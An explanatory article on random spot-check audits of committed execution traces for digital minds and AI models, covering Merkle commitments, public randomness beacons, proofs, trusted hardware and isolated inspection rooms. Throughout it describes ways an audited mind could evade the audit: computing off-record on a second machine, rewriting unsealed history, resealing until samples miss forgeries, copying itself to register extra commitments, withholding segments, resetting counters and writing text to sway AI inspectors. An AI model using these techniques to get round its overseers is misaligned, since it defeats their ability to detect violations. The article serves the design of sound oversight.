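# Random spot-check audits of committed execution traces

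## What is audited, by whom and in what steps

A random spot-check audit of a committed execution trace checks whether a long computation obeyed a rule without examining all of it. The party that ran the computation commits to a record of the whole run that it cannot alter later. A second party picks a few stretches of the record at random, and the first party must show that those stretches obey the rule. Computer scientists developed the method for outsourced computing, where a customer pays to have work done on somebody else's machines. It could also apply to a digital mind, meaning a mind whose thinking is a computation, such as an emulated human brain or an AI with experiences.

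An overseer, perhaps a regulator or a treaty body, audits the mind. The overseer sets the rule, draws the sample and judges the result. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026), an essay on checking AI agreements between states and firms, calls the corresponding parties the verifier and the prover.

### A rule about private thought

Suppose the overseer forbids a software mind to simulate a suffering person. The mind would need no special equipment to break this rule, because running the simulation is just more thinking. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, point out that an AI could create conscious beings inside its own mind and abuse them, and conclude that regulation may have to cover harms "entirely within the private thought of AIs".

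Arbital's *Mindcrime*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, describes several ways to do this harm by accident. A mind trying to predict people may build models of them so detailed that the models are people. A mind considering changes to itself may run, and then erase, large numbers of conscious versions of itself. Even working out what the author of a toaster oven's instructions meant involves modelling another mind. A mind could also build more than one model per living human, so the victims could outnumber the world's population.

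Arbital notes that a superintelligence could kill nobody in the outside world and still contain trillions of people suffering and dying. An overseer who sees only its messages and actions would miss them, which is the reason to audit the computation itself.

An audit needs the rule as a program that takes in a stretch of computation and returns pass or fail, and nobody knows how to write that program. The closest idea is Eliezer Yudkowsky's "nonperson predicate", a test that returns either "definitely not a person" or "don't know". An overseer who fails every "don't know" will punish a lot of harmless computation, but passing them all will allow computations with real victims. Arbital also warns that blanket permission for a class of programs that looks harmless can backfire. For example, a large enough model of gravitating bodies could encode a computer, which could encode a person. Random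 sampling solves none of these problems, because it doesn't make the test more accurate.

Other rules, such as "The mind must run the program it registered, unmodified", can be audited without a theory of consciousness. This rule is close to what existing audits of AI models check, which is whether a provider did the computation it promised to do. For a ban on simulated suffering, auditors would have to check that and also judge what the computation contained.

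### Trace, segment and boundary state

The state of a computation at some moment is everything that determines what it will do next, apart from new input. The trace is the ordered record of the states the computation passes through. A segment is a stretch of the trace that the overseer checks as one unit, and a boundary state is the full state where one segment ends and the next begins. In practice the mind would store only the boundary states and the inputs it received from outside. If the computation is deterministic, anyone who has a boundary state and the inputs that followed it can regenerate the trace up to the next boundary.

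A full saved state has to include more than the model's weights. For fine-tuning, the further training of an existing language model, *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) saves the weights under training, the running averages that the training algorithm keeps, the state of the random number generator, the position in the training schedule, the step counters and the place reached in the data. If any of these is missing, the rerun can take a different course, even though the saved weights look plausible. The list would presumably be longer for a mind, since a snapshot of its long-term memories would not be enough to regenerate its next second of thought.

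The running example from here on is one year of a mind's thinking, cut into one-second segments. A 365-day year has N = 31,536,000 segments and N + 1 boundary states. A sample of 1,000 segments covers less than 17 minutes of the year, or one second in every 31,536. The one-second length is arbitrary. Longer segments mean fewer states to store but more work per check. The seconds are measured on the machine's clock. Bostrom and Shulman hold that subjective time is proportional to the speed of the computation, and on that view a mind running at a thousand times human speed experiences almost 17 minutes in each segment.

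### Hashes, commitments and Merkle trees

The mind has to commit to 31,536,001 boundary states without handing them over. It can do this with a hash function, which turns data of any size into a short code of fixed length, called a hash. According to *A Tour of Emerging Cryptographic Technologies* (Garfinkel, 2021), it is easy to check that given data produce a given hash, and slightly different data produce very different hashes. It is also impractically hard to find data that will produce a given hash, or two pieces of data that share one. A hash therefore works like a fingerprint. WikiLeaks, for example, has posted hashes of sensitive unreleased documents on Twitter so that readers could later detect any change to the documents.

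A hash published in advance is a simple commitment, a short value that fixes data without revealing it. Someone who suspects what the data is can hash the guess and compare it with the published hash, so the committing party usually adds a random string, called a salt, before hashing. Xia and colleagues use a 256-bit salt, which has far too many possible values for anyone to try them all.

One hash of the whole trace would fix it, but then the mind could not show that a single state belonged to the trace without producing all the others. A Merkle tree removes that problem. Take four boundary states, S0 to S3, which enclose three segments, and write H for the hash function (leaving out the salts):

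- The mind hashes each state: h0 = H(S0), h1 = H(S1), h2 = H(S2), h3 = H(S3).
- It joins neighbouring hashes and hashes the pairs: h01 = H(h0, h1) and h23 = H(h2, h3).
- It hashes the two results together: root = H(h01, h23).

The mind publishes only the root. If the overseer later asks for S1, the mind supplies S1 together with h0 and h23. The overseer hashes S1, combines the result with h0 to get h01, combines that with h23, and compares the outcome with the published root. S0, S2 and S3 stay private. A doctored S1 would lead to a different root unless the mind found two inputs with the same hash.

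The tree gains one level each time the number of boundary states doubles. For the year of thinking it needs 25 levels, because 2²⁵ is about 33.6 million and 2²⁴ is too small. With 32-byte hashes, a common length, the mind can link any boundary state to the root with 25 hashes, or 800 bytes, however large the state is.

### Proofs, with and without secrets

A commitment fixes what the mind claims. To check whether the claim is true, the overseer can redo the computation or ask for a cryptographic proof, which is data that lets a checker verify that a stated computation has a stated result without repeating it. If the proof system is sound, a cheating prover has only a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted. A segment proof shows, for one segment, that the mind's program starts from the state behind one hash and, with the given inputs, reaches the state behind another, and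 that the rule's test passes throughout.

A zero-knowledge proof also keeps the checker from learning anything except that the statement is true. *Do You Need a Zero Knowledge Proof?* (Ernstberger, Chaliasos and colleagues, 2024) describes it as proving knowledge of something without revealing the information itself. This is attractive for auditing a mind because the overseer could confirm that a second of thought was lawful without reading it. But a proof system need not have this property. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) presents a working prototype that proves sampled parts of a language model's computation, and makes no zero-knowledge claim for it.

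### The audit in order

Before the year begins, the parties agree on the mind's program, the rule, the segment length, the number of segments to sample and the source of the random draw. Then:

1. The mind runs and records. At the end of each second it saves its boundary state, with the inputs it received during that second.
2. The mind seals the trace. It builds the Merkle tree over the complete record and publishes the root, after which it cannot alter any segment unnoticed.
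3. The overseer draws the challenge. A beacon, which is a public source of random values that nobody can predict or choose, emits a value after the sealing, and a formula agreed in advance turns the value into a list of segment numbers.
4. The mind opens the listed segments and the overseer checks them. The mind supplies the boundary states and the hashes that link them to the root, and the overseer reruns each segment. Alternatively the mind supplies a segment proof and keeps the states to itself.
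5. The overseer accepts the year or imposes a sanction.

Lim and Yong call sealing, the second step, "a commitment step, not a correctness proof". A sealed record can be consistent in form and still contain values that no honest run would produce. Only the fourth step can expose those values, and only in the segments that the overseer opens.

Fixing the record before drawing the sample is an old precaution. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) cites risk-limiting election audits, in which officials draw a publicly seeded random sample from a list of ballots fixed beforehand. If a mind knew the sample before committing its trace, it could clean up the sampled segments and leave the rest unchanged.

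Some audit schemes for AI training already follow this whole sequence closely. In *SciCheck* (2026), a scientist divides a training run into segments and, for each one, saves the complete starting state, a list of the data used, and the final weights. The scientist hashes all these records into a Merkle tree and puts the root on a public ledger. The verifier then chooses segments using randomness generated after the commitment, such as the hash of the ledger's next block. The verifier reruns those segments and measures how far the resulting weights are from the recorded ones.

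The last step requires judgement. If every opened segment passes, the overseer knows that those segments were sound, but has only a probability that the others were. If the mind refuses to open a segment, the overseer needs a policy on refusals, which Lim and Yong leave to whoever deploys their system. If a check fails, the cause may be unclear. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, observes that a mismatch might come from deliberate evasion, a cosmic ray that flipped a bit, or a bug in the checking software. If the overseer treats every fault as cheating, the agreement will soon collapse, but always accepting "malfunction" as an excuse removes most of the deterrent.

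There are two ways to avoid sampling. The mind could supply a full proof covering all 31,536,000 segments, which would leave no violation unchecked but, with present methods, would take far more computing than the thinking itself. Or the overseer could rerun the entire year, which would take about as much computing as the mind used and would reveal every thought to the overseer. Rerunning a mind also raises a moral problem. Bostrom and Shulman hold that two runs of the same program produce twice as much conscious experience as one. If they are right, an overseer who reruns a segment containing a tortured person tortures that person again. Spot checks by rerunning raise the same problem on a smaller scale.

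### Where the idea comes from

Nobody appears to have published a proposal for sampled audits of digital minds. The idea comes from verifiable computation, which studies how a customer can confirm that someone else's computer did the work it was supposed to do. Every measured result so far concerns ordinary AI models.

People who write about digital minds have seen a need for similar audits. *Digital minds must be protected from torture*, a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses how governments could enforce a law against abusing minds on privately owned computers. It assumes that full prevention would require intensive monitoring and leaves the details open. Bostrom and Shulman suggest using a digital mind as an inspector. It would get full access to the hardware, report whether anything criminal is going on, and then discard its memories of the visit. This would protect privacy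 without cryptographic proof, but both sides would have to trust the inspector, and the suggestion doesn't include random sampling.

Cankaya's working paper is the closest in structure, though it is about data centres and rival states. Its general principle is "capture everything, challenge and audit random samples after". The verifier at first receives only hashes of the activity, and can later demand the data behind a random subset of them. An isolated facility then reruns that part of the work and screens it for forbidden uses.

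### The assumption underneath

All five steps concern the trace. They apply to the mind's thinking only if the sealed trace is a true and complete record of the computation the mind performed, which the audit alone does not establish.

Auditing a committed trace cannot detect computation that was never recorded. Suppose a mind has access to two computers. On the first it thinks harmless thoughts for a year and records them faithfully, while on the second it spends an hour simulating a person in agony and records nothing. All 31,536,000 segments of the record would pass, so neither a larger sample nor a full proof would reveal the simulation. A mind with spare capacity could do the same on one machine by running a clean computation alongside its real thinking and committing only the clean one. Lim and Yong acknowledge a milder version of this gap in their own system, which proves runs of a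 version of the language model that uses whole-number arithmetic. They caution that such a proof is not evidence that an earlier run in the model's original arithmetic took place.

Closing the gap requires evidence that the mind does not control. Harack describes hardware that generates commitments while the computation runs, in a way the verifier has reason to believe. Cankaya would install network taps, simple devices that hash all traffic crossing the boundary of a group of servers, and would also monitor the site physically and account for computing resources to expose hidden work. Taps suit AI services, whose work arrives and leaves as messages. They would probably do less for an overseer worried about private thought, because a mind can imagine a suffering person without sending any data. Cankaya's optional commitments to the contents of the machine's memory would help more with this,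 as would requiring the trace to account for everything the hardware could have computed in the year. Either way, the overseer has to inspect and guard physical machines, and any detection probability calculated from the sample is only as reliable as that inspection.

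## Fixing the trace before the sample is drawn

Even if the physical inspection works, so that the mind has one machine and keeps one complete record, the mind could still try to fit that record to the sample. Whether it can succeed depends on what the commitment covers and when the sample becomes known.

### Early schemes for outsourced work

The problem came up in grid computing, where a supervisor splits a huge job among strangers' computers and may pay the owners for the work. Murugesan and Du, in *Uncheatable Grid Computing and Its Application in Drug Discovery*, give the example of a participant who must score 100 million ways of fitting two molecules together and report the best 100. The supervisor gets 100 scores and cannot tell whether the participant scored the rest.

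In 2004, Wenliang Du and colleagues proposed that the participant commit to all the results with a Merkle tree before the supervisor picks inputs at random and recomputes them. A participant who skipped an input cannot fill in the right result after sending the tree's root. For a job with ten billion scores and a sample of 1,000, Murugesan and Du calculated that the supervisor does one computation in ten million. The participant sends 0.53 MB, compared with 20 GB without the tree. *Algorithmic Mechanisms for Reliable Internet-based Computing under Collusion* (2013) notes that the technique works well for large sets of inputs but not for small ones.

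Those scores mostly don't depend on one another, whereas each second of thinking starts where the last one ended. *Distributed Execution with Remote Audit* (Monrose, Wyckoff and Rubin, 1999) had already dealt with dependent steps by cutting a program into units, each starting from the state the previous one left. After the worker has sent a hash of every such state, the verifier chooses one at random and reruns the program from there to the next.

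Both schemes look for skipped work. Monrose and colleagues explicitly exclude malicious workers, who may put in extra effort to corrupt the result. A mind that simulates a suffering person is also doing extra work, so the overseer has to look for something other than skipped work in an opened segment. The method of fixing the record can be used unchanged.

### What the commitment has to cover

Lim and Yong include every boundary state in the commitment exactly once, so neighbouring segments share a single value. If each segment had its own copy, a mind could end segment 7 in one state and start segment 8 from another, and both would pass even though no computation led from the first state to the second. When the state is shared, forging one boundary state and leaving the others alone produces two bad segments. The computation in the earlier segment doesn't lead to the forged state, and the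 computation in the later segment doesn't lead from the forged state to the next committed one. To leave only one bad segment, the mind has to rerun everything after the forgery.

An incomplete state would spoil a rerun and also let the mind choose the missing parts later. If the commitment omits the random seed, for example, the mind can wait for the challenge and then look for a seed that makes the opened segment come out right. If it omits the messages the mind received, the mind can invent one that explains an awkward state. A mind constantly uses outside input and random data, and Monrose and colleagues concede that their method cannot handle programs that use either without extra help from the programmer.

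They also warn of a cut-and-paste attack. When a program repeats a loop, two passes may leave interchangeable states, so a worker could run one pass and submit it twice. To prevent this, they require at least one variable that reflects the computation so far. For a mind, a running segment number inside each state would probably be enough. Without it, a worker running a mind that idles at night could submit the same idle second repeatedly.

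Each state also needs its own secret salt. Once the mind has opened the state at second 500, an overseer can run the mind's program forward, guess at the messages that arrived, and compare the result with the hash for second 501. If the only unknown is a short reply from a friend, a few thousand guesses might find it. A separate salt for each state prevents this comparison, whereas a shared salt would be revealed as soon as the mind opened one state, leaving the others unprotected. The software for NoCherry, the protocol in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, derives all the salts in a commitment from one secret, which is convenient, but a mind that lost the secret could not open any of the states.

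Hashing the record takes little compute. NoCherry salted and committed 100,000 items in 0.2 seconds on a laptop. It publishes the whole list of hashes, at about 67 bytes per item. For the year of thinking, that list would be 2.1 GB, while a Merkle root is a few dozen bytes.

Saving the states can take much longer. Monrose and colleagues timed a search that took 277 seconds on one machine without auditing. It took 1,452 seconds when the worker saved its state at every step, and 458 seconds when it saved after each tenth of the work. Much of the overhead came from a slow Java debugging tool, so the ratios are a poor guide to modern machines. But the choice of segment length is the same for a mind, since shorter segments mean more time spent saving.

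### The "Seal, Then Sample" protocol

Lim and Yong apply the idea to a language model answering a prompt. The model processes the prompt in a series of layers, which they divide into segments, 47 for a model with 1.1 billion parameters and 163 for one with 70 billion. The provider runs the model, then creates and seals a manifest that lists every segment and commits to the values at every segment boundary. The protocol selects segments at random only after the manifest is sealed, and the provider then has to prove those segments.

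The provider must also prove the first and last segments every time. The first ties the run to the customer's prompt and the last ties it to the answer. Without these ties, a valid proof could belong to another conversation. In a simulated service, the provider changed the first token of an answer after making the proof, and the verifier rejected it. Proving the end segments doesn't detect forgery in the middle, because a provider can forge a state halfway through and then compute the last segment honestly from there.

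The verifier makes six checks:

1. It works out from its own copy of the model's specification how the run divides into segments, and checks that they cover the whole run.
2. It checks that the manifest is complete and that neighbouring segments share their boundary values.
3. It identifies the end segments and draws the sample again, using its own sampling policy and the challenge.
4. It checks that the provider has proved exactly those segments, with none missing and none added.
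5. It verifies each proof against the values that the manifest commits to.
6. It compares the first and last segments with the prompt and the answer.

The verifier never takes the sample size from the provider, because the provider could ask for a smaller audit. On small test models, Lim and Yong tried seven kinds of tampering, such as removing a proof, altering a boundary commitment or switching to another sampling policy. The software rejected all seven.

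The rule about end segments would need to change for a mind. A language model takes in one prompt and gives one answer, but a mind may exchange messages all year, and proving every segment in which it sends or receives one could eliminate most of the work saved by sampling. An overseer could instead require proofs of the first and last segments of the year and sample the rest. It would then have to compare the messages in the record with those that passed through the network taps, because otherwise the mind could record a conversation that never happened.

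### Why the sample has to come second

The easiest source of randomness for choosing segments is the commitment itself. Both sides hash the sealed manifest and derive the segment numbers from the result. Cryptographers call this the Fiat–Shamir transform, and it saves a round of messages. Anyone can reproduce the sample, but the party that wrote the manifest can also compute it before handing the manifest over. If the sample includes a bad segment, that party can change something harmless, such as a salt, and seal the manifest again to get a new sample.

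Let q be the escape probability, the chance that a random sample misses every bad segment. The first attempt succeeds with probability q, the second is the first success with probability (1 − q)q, the third with (1 − q)²q, and so on. The expected number of attempts is

q + 2(1 − q)q + 3(1 − q)²q + … = 1/q.

An audit that catches a violation 95% of the time has q = 0.05, so a mind that can reseal in private needs about 20 attempts on average to get past it. If the audit catches 99.9% of violations, the mind needs about 1,000.

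Lim and Yong measured this on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They forged one interior boundary, so that two of the 25 segments eligible for sampling would fail a check, and resealed until the sample missed both. With ten segments in the sample, a single fair draw would catch the forgery 65% of the time. Over 200 trials, the search needed three attempts on average, close to the predicted 2.86, and at most 16. Each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds on a laptop, because resealing doesn't require running the model again. At that rate, 20 attempts take a quarter of a second, and even an audit with an escape probability of one in a million could be beaten in about three and a half hours. A bigger sample is therefore a poor defence, unless it includes every segment.

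Pooling the commitments of several parties gives only limited protection. In *VeriLLM* (2025), a scheme for language models that run on a network of independent machines, every machine posts a Merkle root, and the hash of all the roots together is the seed for the sample. The paper argues that nobody can predict the sample when committing. That seems wrong for the last machine to post, if it can see the other roots, because it can try different roots of its own and compute the sample for each. A mind audited by itself would always be in that position, since there are no other roots to wait for.

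### Randomness from outside

If the random value comes from elsewhere and appears only after sealing, resealing in private is useless, because the mind cannot know in advance which commitments will lead to a sample that misses the forgery. Lim and Yong checked this by keeping one forged manifest fixed and drawing the sample under 2,000 different outside values. With ten segments in the sample, the forgery escaped 33.9% of the time, close to the expected 35%. The outside values were numbered test strings, so the test covers the order of events but not the security of any real beacon.

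A prototype beacon, described on the *Interoperable Randomness Beacons* page of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), publishes 512 random bits every 60 seconds. Each block has a number, a time stamp, a signature and a hash of the previous block, so even the operator cannot change earlier blocks undetected. NoCherry uses drand, a beacon that a group of organisations runs jointly and that emits a value every three seconds. No member can predict or steer the output unless enough of them collude. NoCherry rules out RANDAO, the random value that the Ethereum blockchain generates, because the participants who propose the last blocks in a cycle can bias it, and a mind with enough money might pay them to do so.

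A beacon also protects the mind, because an overseer who chose the segments could go straight to the minutes when the mind was talking to its lawyer. NIST's goals for public randomness include preventing auditors from biasing a selection, protecting them from accusations that they did, and keeping the people they audit from knowing the selection in advance.

To turn the beacon value into segment numbers, *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for auditing AI training, hashes it together with what the provider has committed to. In simplified form:

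seed = H(commitment, beacon value).

Including the commitment in the agreed formula ties the sample to one particular trace. The formula must also specify how the seed becomes a list of segments. *Randomness Beacon Applications* (Brandão, 2021) says that, in general, public randomness must be used in a precisely specified deterministic process if outsiders are to audit the result. It also distinguishes freshness from unpredictability. Last week's lottery numbers were unpredictable before the draw but would be no use for choosing tomorrow's sample.

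The audit rules must also fix in advance which beacon value counts. A mind that could pick among past values, or delay until a convenient one came up, could again search for a favorable sample. NoCherry prevents this by requiring each commitment to name the current beacon round and taking the sample from two rounds later. A server that receives the commitment too late must refuse it and may not move on to the next round. With three-second rounds, this leaves between two and five seconds to register. An audit of a year's thinking can allow far more time. For example, the mind might have to seal its trace by midnight, with the sample coming from the first beacon value after noon the next day. The wait does no harm because nothing in the trace can change during those twelve hours.

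### One commitment per period

A beacon doesn't help if the mind can register several commitments before the value appears and then present whichever one escapes detection. Suppose each commitment alone would be detected with probability P, and the samples are independent. A mind with g commitments is caught only if all g samples expose it, so it escapes with probability 1 − P^g. If an audit detects a single commitment 95% of the time, five commitments raise the escape probability from 5% to about 23%. In NoCherry's example, the audit samples 100 of 1,000 items, ten of which are bad, and five hidden attempts raise the escape probability from 0.35 to 0.88.

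The overseer therefore has to accept exactly one commitment for each period and know which one it is before the draw. In NoCherry, the two sides agree on a name for the commitment, such as "this mind, this year", and on a set of independent servers that must each sign a receipt for it. Each server registers only one commitment per name, so a second commitment under that name can't collect all the receipts as long as at least one server is honest.

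Because the beacon is public, the mind learns its sample as soon as everyone else does. If the sample is bad, the mind could stay silent, blame an unresponsive server, and start again under a new name. To prevent this, the overseer queries every server directly after the draw and counts any commitment registered there, whether or not the mind mentioned it. This rule is harsh on honest parties, because a real server fault makes them fail the audit when they might otherwise have been allowed to retry.

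All this assumes that the mind has one identity. NoCherry admits that signing keys are trivial to make and leaves it to whoever runs the audit to tie keys to accountable institutions. This is harder with software minds, which can copy themselves. If the rule were one commitment per mind, a mind could make a copy and have it seal the same trace again as its own. One commitment per machine per period looks safer, and it fits the physical inspection the audit needs anyway.

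### Refusals and lost data

Once the mind knows the sample, its best remaining move may be to withhold a segment by refusing to open it, missing the deadline, or reporting a disk failure. If the overseer excuses even one missing segment, a mind with a single bad segment can always pass the audit, however large the sample. NoCherry therefore counts a selected segment that is not opened as a failure, and cites financial audit standards that do the same when an auditor cannot examine a selected item. The rule also catches a mind that committed to a made-up hash with no state behind it.

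Lim and Yong describe measures a service could take, such as recording missed deadlines and tying every retry to the original request, but their software doesn't enforce either. Without a deadline, a mind can delay the result indefinitely without ever refusing to give it.

If a lost state counts as a failed audit, honest minds will sometimes fail. If one saved state in 10,000 becomes unreadable and the audit needs 1,000 of them, the chance that at least one is missing is about 10%. If only one in a million becomes unreadable, the chance falls to 0.1%. So the overseer would have to require backup copies, which would also make a claim of disk failure much less believable.

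### A mind that never stops

The natural time to seal a language model's trace is when it finishes its answer. For a mind that runs for decades, the overseer has to choose a sealing period. The table assumes one-second segments, a saved state of 1 GB (a round figure, and a real mind's state could be far larger), and a mind that deletes each period's record after the audit.

| Sealing period | Segments under one root | Longest wait between act and sealing | Storage for boundary states |
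|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 31,536,000 | 365 days | 31.5 million GB |
| Day | 86,400 | 24 hours | 86,400 GB |
| Hour | 3,600 | 1 hour | 3,600 GB |

A better reason than storage to seal often is that the mind can rewrite anything it has not yet sealed. Suppose a mind seals its trace only on 31 December, and in March it spends an hour simulating a person in agony. It could go back to the state before that hour, run a harmless hour instead, and rerun its life from there. The new trace would have no bad segments, so it would pass even a full proof. The mind would need spare computing power to catch up by 31 December, and the new trace would have to contain the same messages that other people had already received from it, which may be difficult. Under daily sealing, the mind would have to do all this before midnight.

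Each new period must begin with the committed state that ended the last one. Otherwise the mind could swap states between periods, just as it could swap them between segments that keep separate copies.

Sealing the trace more often doesn't require opening more segments. A sample of 1,000 a year is fewer than three a day, or about one every nine hours. NoCherry has a suitable mode, which computes a pseudorandom number for each item from the beacon value and the commitment, and adds the item to the sample if the number is below a threshold. With the threshold set to select one segment in 31,536, there would be nothing to open in about nine hours out of ten. The drawback is that the mind soon learns whether the sample included any of a bad hour, and can decide whether to risk another.

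The overseer can counter this by reserving the right to open more segments later. In Lim and Yong's design, the verifier can request further segments under the same commitments, up to all of them, but only if the provider still has the trace. This is a reason to keep records well past the first draw. When the trace is of a mind, storing it is dangerous as well as expensive, because every boundary state is a complete copy of the mind that a thief could run. The provider can store less by keeping one state per hour, together with all the inputs and salts, and regenerating the rest on demand. A year then takes 8,760 GB. But opening one second near the end of an hour requires the mind to live through most of that hour again, including any suffering in it.

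Nearly all of the delay comes from the sealing period and the time needed for checking. Drawing the sample adds almost nothing, as NoCherry's receipts typically arrived about four seconds after submission. The delay can be long for a fast mind. At a thousand times human speed, an hour on the machine's clock is six weeks of experience, and a day is 2.7 years. If such a mind began torturing a person just after an hourly seal, that person could suffer for six weeks before the overseer could draw a sample.

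## How one opened segment is checked, and what it reveals

Once the beacon has fixed the sample, the mind has to show that each listed segment is sound. Let segment k run from boundary state Sₖ₋₁ to boundary state Sₖ, and write xₖ for the inputs the mind received during that second. The segment passes if:

1. Sₖ₋₁, Sₖ and xₖ, with their salts, match the hashes under the sealed root.
2. The agreed program, started from Sₖ₋₁ and given xₖ, ends in Sₖ.
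3. The rule's test returns "pass" on everything the program computes along the way.

If the hashes don't match, the mind has failed to produce the data it committed to. If the program ends in a different state, either the record is false or a machine malfunctioned. If only the rule's test fails, the record is true, and either the mind broke the rule or the test gave the wrong result. Cankaya makes a similar distinction for AI data centres, treating missing or mismatched data as an outright failure and a rerun with a different result as grounds for an investigation.

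### Why later segments still pass

Suppose a program adds 3 in every segment, so an honest trace reads 0, 3, 6, 9, 12. A cheat adds 4 in the second segment and 3 in the others, which gives 0, 3, 7, 10, 13. Every state from the third onwards is wrong, but only the segment from 3 to 7 breaks the program's rule. The later segments correctly add 3 to a wrong starting state, so an overseer who opened only the last segment would find no error, even though the final answer is false.

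Likewise, if a mind implants a false memory in itself in March and computes correctly from then on, its April segments all pass, even though they start from a corrupted state.

AFTUNE, a system for auditing companies that train and run AI models for customers, has the same property. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents it as an advantage. If the sample misses a bad segment, the overseer can still test every other segment against the commitments, because they stay fixed. But a pass in those segments is no evidence about the missed one.

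The number of bad segments depends on what the mind changed. The agreed program sits outside the state, so a mind that swaps it for another program will fail the check in every later segment where the two programs behave differently. A mind that alters its own memories or learned weights changes the state itself, which can produce just one bad segment. An overseer would therefore want to keep as much as possible fixed and outside the state. That is easy for a language model that has finished training, but a mind that learns has to keep changing its weights.

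Poisoned training data are an intermediate case. If a provider replaces some of the customer's examples with malicious ones, only checks of the segments that read data can detect it, because the rest of the training is computed correctly from the false data. Jin and colleagues consider an attack with 1,401 poisoned examples, which would affect at least 22 of these segments. A customer who checks a random tenth of all the segments that read data has about a 90% chance of checking at least one affected segment.

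### Rules that span many segments

The overseer can check whether a mind followed some rules by looking at one second of its computation. Examples are "run the registered program" and, if a working test exists, a ban on simulating suffering people. A mind that tried to evade the ban by simulating its victim a little each second would have to store the half-finished simulation in between, and a complete boundary state includes it.

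Other rules concern totals or patterns. Suppose the mind may spend at most one hour a year, or 3,600 seconds, building detailed models of real people, and it spends 5,000. Each of those seconds is lawful on its own. The overseer could not detect the excess from a sample of 1,000 segments, which would contain an average of 0.16 of these seconds, compared with 0.11 if the mind had stopped at the limit.

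The usual remedy is to carry a running summary in the state. Here the summary is a counter c, which starts the year at zero. The segment relation gains two conditions:

cₖ = cₖ₋₁ + mₖ and cₖ ≤ 3,600,

where mₖ is 1 if the mind modelled a real person during segment k and 0 if it did not. If the mind counts honestly, it passes the limit at the 3,601st such second, and every segment from there to the end of the year fails. If it leaves 1,400 seconds uncounted, it creates 1,400 bad segments.

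But it can do better by counting correctly up to 3,000 and then setting the counter back to 1,000 in one segment. Every other segment passes, so a violation spread over 5,000 seconds can be detected in only one segment.

For totals, the overseer can prevent this by moving the count out of the state and into the Merkle tree. The mind attaches each mₖ to the leaf for Sₖ, and every node above carries the sum of the marks below it. Each hash covers the sums as well as the hashes beneath it. When the mind opens a segment, the overseer adds up the sums along the path to the root and rejects any negative number. To hide 1,400 seconds, the mind needs at least 1,400 segments that would fail if opened, since a false sum higher in the tree makes every leaf below it fail when opened. This works only for sums, so a rule about order, such as "rest for a day after each hour of modelling", still needs a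 summary in the state.

The overseer also has to choose the summaries before the year begins. Cankaya points out that an overseer can screen old records again with newer software, so a cheat has to anticipate tests that nobody has written yet. That works for rules about single segments, but if the overseer thinks of a limit on modelling people only after the year has begun, the trace will contain no counter for it, and the overseer can get the total only by rerunning the year.

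### Three ways to check

The overseer can check the segment by rerunning it in the open, having it rerun somewhere sealed off (in protected hardware or an isolated room), or checking a zero-knowledge proof of it.

| Method | What the overseer learns | Computing per segment | What the parties must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open replay | The mind's whole state, its inputs and its thoughts in that second | About as much as the original second | The mind must trust the overseer with a copy of itself |
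| Protected hardware | Pass or fail | One rerun, usually on slower hardware | Both sides must trust the chip and its maker |
| Isolated room | Pass or fail, perhaps with the hashes that failed | At least three reruns, plus guards and inspections | Each side trusts its own computer, and both inspect the simple parts they share |
| Zero-knowledge proof | That the segment passes | Often 1,000 times the original or more | Both sides must trust the proof system and its software |

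Open replay takes the fewest resources, but opening a single segment exposes most of the mind's private information. A boundary state is a complete copy of the mind, so it includes the mind's long-term memories, its opinions of its friends, and any secrets they have told it. The overseer could also run the copy and question it. Opening another 999 segments would reveal little more than some moments from the rest of the year.

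A zero-knowledge proof would hide the memories, messages and thoughts, but the overseer would still know which second was checked and which program the mind runs. According to Cankaya, the standard proof systems for AI models keep the weights private but reveal the model's architecture, because it determines the structure of the proof.

#### Protected hardware

AFTUNE checks segments inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that hides a program and its data even from the machine's operating system and can produce a signed statement of which program is running. The provider trains the model on ordinary chips and sends the customer hashes of the boundary states. Later the customer picks a segment. The protected area loads the recorded states, checks them against the hashes, reruns the computation and compares the result with the record. It returns only a verdict,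 so the customer never sees the model's weights.

The test machine had 16 GB of protected memory, too little to train a large language model, so Jin and colleagues divided the computation by layers as well as by time. One segment might cover four layers over eight training steps. For Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, recording at that segment size made training 21% slower and took 146 GB of storage for every 2,048 training examples. Checking one segment took 48 seconds, compared with less than a second in the original training. Checking every segment would have taken more than an hour and a half of protected computing for about 76 seconds of training, unless the customer spread the work over several machines. Running everything inside the protected area from the start was worse, taking 211 seconds instead of 7 for a small image model.

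If a mind is built in layers, an overseer could split it into groups of layers for checking, so the protected hardware would never hold the whole mind at once. This works well for checking that the registered program was run, but less well for enforcing a ban on simulated suffering, because a few layers may not be enough to tell whether the whole contains a person.

Everything depends on the chip. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that a compromised protected area would undermine their guarantees.

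#### An isolated room

Cankaya thinks rival states could never agree to trust the same chip. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing only the trace chemicals in its silicon, which is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. The working paper therefore proposes an isolated room, possibly as small as three server racks, inside the audited party's building.

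The room contains at least three computers from different suppliers. The audited party trusts one, the overseer trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. Fibre-optic splitters, simple enough for both sides to inspect under a microscope, send every computer the same data. The overseer's request comes in over a one-way link. Each computer checks and reruns the chosen work separately, and a verdict leaves the room only if they all agree.

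The trusted computers don't have to be fast, because each can send the heavy computation to an untrusted machine. It sends the inputs but not the result that the audited party claimed, so a sabotaged machine would have to fake a match without access to that result.

The result leaves the room through the audited party's equipment, which re-sends the signal and so removes anything hidden in the light or its timing. The overseer's computer gets a copy to confirm that nobody changed the verdict. By default, the room releases no more than the hashes the overseer asked about. The overseer's computer could still leak a little information by failing on purpose. Each failure can carry one bit out of the room, so the two sides must agree on how many failures to tolerate. Cankaya warns that even a few bits could matter.

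The design is a working draft and nobody has built it, but nuclear warhead inspectors have used comparable systems that examine secret data and output only a yes or no.

Cankaya would use AI inspectors in the room to check rules that require judgement. These inspectors would have to resist manipulative text, because an audited AI's reasoning could include arguments for its own innocence, written to persuade the inspector.

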